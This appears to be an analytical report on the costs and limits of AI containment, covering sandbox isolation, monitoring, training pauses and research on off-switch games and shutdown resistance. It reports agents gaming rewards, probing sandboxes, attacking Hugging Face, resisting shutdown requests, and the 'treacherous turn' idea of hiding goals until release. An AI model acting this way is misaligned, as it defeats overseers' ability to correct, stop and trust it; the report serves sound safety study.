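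A search service that returns old copies of web pages would be less useful. When Huang and colleagues rescored the same set of answers after 30 days, the average fell from 69.0 to 61.4 because the underlying web pages had changed. An agent working from month-old pages might score lower by a similar amount on such tasks. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) also found that agents without real-time browsing often gave outdated answers. Old pages are a serious problem for checking hotel prices but would hardly affect the date-fixing agent.

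The gain of 7.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam probably overstates how much performance a model would lose in isolation, because it could still run code in a sealed sandbox. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) has the same problem. It found that strong models improved in every field tested, from mathematics to biomedicine, with a sandbox that had internet access, but it compared them with models that had no computer at all. An air-gapped sandbox might have produced much of the same gain.

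Monitoring also has a running cost. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though the figure varies widely between jobs. At that rate, a test that uses $1 million of computing needs about $200,000 more for monitoring. Isolating agents does not necessarily remove this cost, since OpenAI now requires both isolation and monitoring for its riskiest work.

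### Safety tests in a sealed environment

Isolation can make safety tests less informative. A hacking test is supposed to show what a model could do for a criminal, who would have internet access. In a sealed sandbox the model can't download a tool, read about a newly discovered flaw or find a leaked password, so it may seem less dangerous than it is. AISI left its connection open in July partly for this reason.

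In its July account of its own incidents, Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to weigh "the realism provided by internet access" against the risks, but did not propose an answer. The rules it published a month later made sealed tests the default, with exceptions allowed.

A tester could follow the same principle by running most attempts in a sealed environment and a few with a live connection while a person watches. The live runs would show whether the sealed ones had missed something important. But rare behaviour would probably not appear in so few runs, so testers would still need the sealed environment to look for it at scale.

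Incomplete isolation can also ruin a test without causing a security incident. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) turned off web search for its agents, but a second tool could still search the web. Agents tried to use that tool in only 15 of 8,424 runs (0.18%). The team still discarded all five blocks of results in which this happened, and did not have the resources to repeat the whole experiment.

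### Tasks that agents cannot finish

Blocking a resource can make a task impossible. In May, OpenAI unintentionally set two impossible tasks, which led agents to probe the package store and start a message board.

In July the tasks were difficult for a different reason. ExploitGym's own builders suspected that some of its problems had no solution, according to Fortune. The 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 93% of those discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

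(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Redwood Research reports that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task. Testers should therefore check again that every task is solvable after they close the network. The finding does not mean that isolation caused the July attack, since an internet connection would not have made an unsolvable problem solvable.

Habits that agents learn in training can carry over to later work. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents picked up their habit of probing during training when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a test site that offered no way to set it. The agent took control of its machine, changed the time and earned a reward. A developer that trains models in a badly prepared sandbox may therefore be teaching them to get around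 restrictions.

Anthropic tested a related idea by training a model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The experiment covered rewards for cheating in general, so it does not show how much harm impossible tasks alone cause. Preventing such flaws takes a lot of work. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems including broken tasks, and it put them back into use only after repairs.

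One remedy is to let an agent stop. OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. But a model that earns credit for giving up might abandon a hard problem it could have solved, and a hacking test would then underestimate its ability. The graders have to distinguish a broken task from a difficult one, which is hardest on problems that nobody has solved.

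### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment work and delayed parts of the development and release of Astra.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Some of the delay affected safety work, which needs the same computers and models. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when it moved jobs to the new, more secure environments. On 18 August, a significant number of other jobs involving Astra were still waiting.

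Anthropic also paused higher-risk training for several weeks, along with outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. The largest disruption to staff work that it has reported came earlier, from the security effort that began in April. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

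The work of the 150 engineers therefore counts as spending on prevention, not as a cost of responding to the July incidents. Anthropic has not published how long they spent on it, but an average of two months each would add up to 25 years of engineering time. Delaying features may have cost the company more than the engineers' salaries.

Stopping a system can set its developer back much less if staff notice a problem early. In February, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. The company went back to a version saved before the behaviour appeared, losing three days of training, and changed the training environments before continuing.

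As a rough estimate, a developer would save training time if better isolation prevented one two-week pause a year and slowed the affected training by less than 3.8%, since two weeks is 3.8% of a year. This estimate leaves out the computing and staff that isolation requires. It also leaves out the investigation after an incident and any harm to other companies, and including these two would justify a larger slowdown.

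### Customers who lose a model

A shutdown affects customers only if it reaches the systems they use. OpenAI reported that the July incident did not affect the availability of its products, even though much of its research had stopped. The June export-control order cut customers off from two Anthropic models within hours, but this was still far less than losing a whole provider.

Smaller interruptions may be more common. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to raise false alarms, which can also affect work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI says people using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. Businesses often use the API for automated jobs that nobody watches, so a false alarm overnight could prevent a company's morning stock orders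 from being placed.

Long tasks are more exposed to false alarms than short ones, as a simple example shows. Suppose a safeguard wrongly stops one harmless action in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. A task with 50 actions then has about a 5% chance of an interruption. For a task with 500 actions, the chance is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39, or 39%.

Customers can limit the damage by keeping a second model ready. EverydayBench gives some idea of what they would lose by switching. Claude Opus 5.5 met the test's standard on 55% of jobs, compared with 49% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 25% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, so a customer who relied on Opus 5.5 would lose much less by switching to GPT-6.1 Sol than to Haiku 5.5.

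These figures apply only if the backup works well with the customer's own software. At the same effort setting, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 22% of jobs under one control program and 13% under another. A customer therefore needs to try the backup on real work before an emergency. The backup should also come from a different provider, or run on the customer's own machines, if it is meant to keep working after an order against a whole company. Hugging Face had to make such a switch in the middle of its July investigation.

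### Who pays, and who has a reason to act

The people who pay for containment are often not the ones it protects:

| Cost | Who pays first | Likely effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated agents do less work | The developer | Staff ask for exceptions to the network rules |
| Monitoring uses computing power | The developer | The developer monitors only the work it considers risky |
| Sealed tests take longer to prepare | The developer or outside tester | Testers run tasks that nobody has checked |
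| Training stops | The developer | Staff look for reasons to dismiss an alert |
| A public model goes offline | Customers, and the developer through lost sales | The developer waits for stronger evidence |
| An agent attacks before anyone stops it | The victim | The developer acts too late |

The developer pays for nearly all the precautions, but Hugging Face had to repair its own systems after the July attack. The expense of precautions is also easier to measure than the attacks they prevent. An executive can see in a budget that monitoring takes 20% more computing power, but can only guess how many break-ins it stopped.

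A hospital that relies on a model has good reason to object to a sudden shutdown, even if the same model is attacking somebody else. If the hospital has a tested backup, the provider can act sooner and do less harm. Providers could tell customers in advance which model would replace theirs and let them practise switching.

Competition gives developers another reason to delay a pause. A company that pauses for two weeks while its rivals continue loses two weeks to them, but if they all pause, their relative positions stay about the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded to OpenAI's pause by saying its own safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Twelve days after that article, Anthropic disclosed its own pause in higher-risk training.

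Anthropic said in the same announcement that the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable and effective way for the industry to coordinate its pace. Verification matters because a company could announce a pause and keep training in private. Coordination would help less in an emergency cut-off, which has to happen before competitors can agree.

Despite these incentives, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped valuable work without an agreement or a government order, but they did so after serious incidents had become public. A company that has just had to explain a break-in has much more to gain from a visible pause than one whose monitor has raised an ambiguous alert that no outsider knows about. Making developers pay for the damage their agents do to others would give them more reason to act on ambiguous alerts too.

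## Arguments that containment cannot be relied on, and the replies

The drawbacks of isolation and shutdown are justified only if the measures work. Some researchers doubt that they can work against a very capable AI, though most of their arguments predate today's agents. These arguments usually concern a system at least as clever as the people guarding it, called an AGI (artificial general intelligence), or a far cleverer one, called a superintelligence.

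### Someone has to read the answers

An AI that sends nothing out is useless, so even otherwise perfect containment must let some output through. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in their 2012 paper on oracles that an AI which only answers questions might still trick, bribe or blackmail its operators into giving it more freedom. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, would not let a sufficiently intelligent, untrusted AGI hold two-way conversations. If it were more intelligent still, they would have staff handle even its log files with great care.

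The argument that an AI could persuade people to release it draws partly on a role-playing game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI and persuaded other players to let him out, although they had a financial incentive to refuse. Others later repeated the result. The game shows that one person can persuade another, but a player has less at stake than the operator of a dangerous system. A company can also require several people to agree before anyone changes a network setting. When one of AISI's agents put pressure on a software maintainer in July 2026, the maintainer refused.

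The usual reply is that the AI's output can be restricted. If an AI may answer only yes or no, ten answers can convey only one of 2^10, or 1,024, possible messages. That leaves little room for persuasion, but it can be enough for useful work. Ten well-chosen questions could locate a single faulty line in a 1,000-line program. But a person would then have to write the repair, which was the job the company wanted the agent to do. Babcock and colleagues consider it effective to limit an AI to a few multiple-choice answers, but say this would severely reduce its usefulness and make it harder to develop and study.

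Even a short answer can do harm if people act on it. If an engineer asks whether it is safe to restart a chemical plant, a wrong "yes" could be disastrous. Limiting an AI to short answers therefore works best when people can check an answer more easily than they could have found it. For example, if the AI identifies a faulty line of code, an engineer can look at that line and see whether it is faulty. If nobody can check the answer, people must either trust the AI or ignore it.

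Companies have instead let agents write whole programs and send messages. The output argument is therefore a stronger objection to wide use of an untrusted system than to the sandbox. An operator could still limit a new model to a narrow output channel during its first tests, and widen the channel as evidence about the model accumulates.

### No procedure can judge every program

Suppose an operator wants a checker that examines any program and lets it run only if it will not harm people. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that a perfect checker is impossible. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the task of telling whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input. The proof then takes five steps:

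1. Assume that a procedure called Harm can always tell whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and does something harmful if T stops.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and otherwise it does not.
4. Ask Harm about the new program. The answer reveals whether T stops.
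5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Containing it perfectly would then require judging every program correctly.

The mathematics is sound, but its implications are disputed. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at Cambridge University, traces the core of the mathematics to a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem shows that no procedure can be right about every program, but engineers check particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and researchers have proved much more complicated software correct, including an operating system.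 CSER adds that developers can write programs so that they are easier to check, and could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

An operator can also refuse whatever she cannot verify. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a machine when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it to act otherwise. The second requirement makes the task impossible. A rule that refuses any program containing the harmful step would block every program built in step 2. It would block a program wrongly only when T never halts, and then the operator loses nothing, because the program would have run forever without producing a result.

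A checker that blocks everything is perfectly safe but useless, so the practical question is how many useful actions a cautious checker would refuse. The halting problem doesn't settle that question, and the proof that it is unsolvable assumes a machine with unlimited memory. A checker could in principle follow a real, isolated computer until it stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would show that it loops forever. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so nobody could do this for a computer of ordinary size.

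Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods can help, though their error rate can only be made arbitrarily small, never zero. They doubt that formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program meets its specification, could contain a superintelligence. They argue that it works for restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling, but an AI meant to tackle epidemics or climate change would need to take in information about the whole world.

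This practical doubt is more troubling than the theorem, because nobody knows how to prove that a large trained model is harmless. An operator can try to verify something narrower, such as whether traffic from a sandbox can reach the internet. Engineers can check this without predicting what the model will do, although they may miss flaws, as OpenAI's engineers did before July.

### A reason to resist shutdown

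Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, summarizes the next argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with almost any goal is less likely to achieve it if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) analyses when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In the game, a robot works for a person but is unsure what that person wants. The robot is considering one action. It can take the action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the robot off.

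Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with a chance of 0.6 and −10 with a chance of 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows which case is true and vetoes the action if it is bad. The robot's expected results are:

Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Proposing the action: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does better by 4 if it leaves the switch working, because a veto prevents a loss that it also wants to avoid. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, proposing an action is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

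The result depends on the assumptions that the robot aims only to benefit the person, that it is uncertain how to do so, and that the person decides correctly. It also depends on the game having a single round and on the robot losing nothing by asking.

Changing the assumption about the person shows how much depends on it. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e in both cases, proposing is worth

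0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10) × e = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The limit falls as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of proposing to a person who never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

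In this version, the robot defers to a person only if that person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. That is sensible for a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler, an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. It is less reassuring for a very capable AI, which might trust its own judgement more than anyone else's and be wrong to do so.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and extends the analysis to any pattern of errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are not fully rational, a robot will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about what they want. Developers can't make robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people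 want is not much help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The person may also know less than the AI. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has code that would delete some files. The code suits either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the assistant knows which kind of code it has, and only the user knows which version is running. All four combinations are equally likely:

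| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only on the new version, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even when the user is perfectly rational and the assistant wants only to help, the best plan sometimes bypasses the off switch. This problem would be solved if one side shared all its information, but Garber and colleagues show that adding limited communication can make the AI defer less.

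*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions whether an AI would always want to learn what people prefer. An AI built to give extra weight to the worst outcomes might avoid asking, because the answer could mislead it. An AI might also mishear the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a robot thinks a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the robot misheard more than about one answer in 82, it would do better not to ask.

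An error in the robot's programming can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown instruction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) models a robot with a 10% chance of a mistake in its description of what the person values. In half of those cases, the mistake makes the robot ignore a shutdown instruction and cause a loss of 50. The average loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, while the best possible result is a gain of 2, so the person would be better off without the robot. If the programmers instead force the robot to obey, the person can gain 0.9 on average, provided that the robot can't avoid situations in which the shutdown button works. Carey concludes that the theorems are no substitute for a working button.

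Developers could also give a machine several goals in order of priority, with safety goals ranked above the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes this approach and proves that, across the range of situations it considers, no single reward can make an agent meet all the standard conditions for accepting correction. Carey's problem would remain if the programmers made a mistake in one of the safety goals.

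### How models respond to a request to stop

None of this proves that an AI would resist a shutdown when it mattered most. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a system may have several goals, and that respect for people's wishes could be one of them. A catastrophe would also defeat many goals that the system might otherwise achieve by staying on, and an urgent request to stop is evidence that something is going wrong. Thorstad compares this with his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

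The comparison depends on the AI having learned to care about such requests. This is plausible for a model that mostly works as intended, but an operator may need the off switch because its training went wrong.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow it reduced the rate to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Thorstad objects that the experiment used only one kind of task, in which nobody could be harmed. In follow-up work at Google DeepMind, clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models.

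*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of situations. It inserted requests to stop into records of 150 coding tasks and sessions, then recorded how seven models responded in 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6% on a second and 1.4% on records of real developers' work. The highest failure rate for any model on a single set was 11.7%, for the openly published Qwen 3.8 27B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 almost always complied.

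Many of the models' stated reasons were mundane. Some responses expressed doubt that the request was genuine, while others put the task first or described it as nearly finished. But in the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature.

Without a way to check signatures, Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of tests on the second set of tasks, up from zero. Models that stopped readily were also prone to obeying false stop requests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 planted in the data it was reading. An operator who wants models to obey real requests and ignore false ones therefore has to give them a reliable way to tell the difference.

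These rates suggest that today's models rarely resist a clear, verified request during coding work, but the rates are still too high for an operator to rely on requests alone. About 1,200 agents used OpenAI's message board in July. If an operator asked that many agents to stop, a failure rate of 0.8% would leave about ten running, and 3.6% would leave about 43.

### Good behaviour until it is too late

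A system might also give no sign of trouble while people can still stop it. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which cars and robots become safer over the years as they become smarter. Developers then test a much more capable AI in a sandbox, where it behaves better and better. They let it out, and it turns against them. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". A weak AI with harmful goals may best serve those goals by cooperating until nobody can stop it, so good behaviour in a sandbox may reveal little about what it would do outside.

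The AI need not have planned this from the start. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do so only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which serves the goal better. Its earlier good behaviour was genuine, but it depended on the AI's limited abilities.

How much a tester can learn from good behaviour depends on how well a system can hide. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful goals and is concealing them. If such a model never makes a mistake, it passes every test, and the chance is still 10% after a thousand of them. If it gives itself away in 1% of tests, and the tests are independent, the chance after n clean results is

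(0.1 × 0.99^n) / (0.1 × 0.99^n + 0.9).

This is 3.9% after 100 tests and 0.07% after 500. Repeating the same test would help much less, because a model that hides successfully once may succeed the same way every time.

Reasoning traces have so far often revealed what models were hiding, so studying contained models does produce evidence. However, more capable models may hide more.

Containment also gives developers time. While a system waits for a chance to act, it works under observation, and developers can design new tests, examine the calculations inside it, or retrain or replace it. Bostrom anticipates this reply and argues that an AI might not mind being replaced if it expected its successor to have similar goals. It might even fail in a way that led developers to trust the next version too much. That is possible, but the AI would have to predict both its successor's goals and its developers'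 reaction, and each wrong prediction would give people another chance to notice what it was doing.

Time helps only if operators keep the protection in place. In Bostrom's story, the developers let the AI out because it had behaved well. An operator who expands a model's access after every month without an incident makes the same mistake gradually. Before each expansion, the operator should ask how much damage the model could do with the new access if its good behaviour were misleading, and whether a cut-off would still work.

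Babcock and colleagues meant containment to be one safeguard among several. They recommend designing the AI itself carefully, isolating it in several layers, and detecting attempted escapes so that developers can shut it down before it gets through the next layer. Their 2016 requirements also include logs that the AI cannot alter. The requirements ban storing information that persists from one test to another, so the message board at OpenAI would have violated them.

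Each safeguard can make up for some of the others' weaknesses. Training a model to accept correction reduces how often isolation has to hold. Isolation limits the damage if the training fails, and a monitor may notice an escape attempt. Combining safeguards helps less if one flaw can defeat several of them.

Babcock and colleagues expected containment to become stronger as AI became more capable. In 2016 they thought researchers needed only "light" measures, which take about as much effort as using a software library, and were unlikely to adopt anything more. They doubted such measures would be enough for an AI that had shown it could improve itself. OpenAI's decision in October 2026 to train its most advanced models without internet access goes well beyond light containment.
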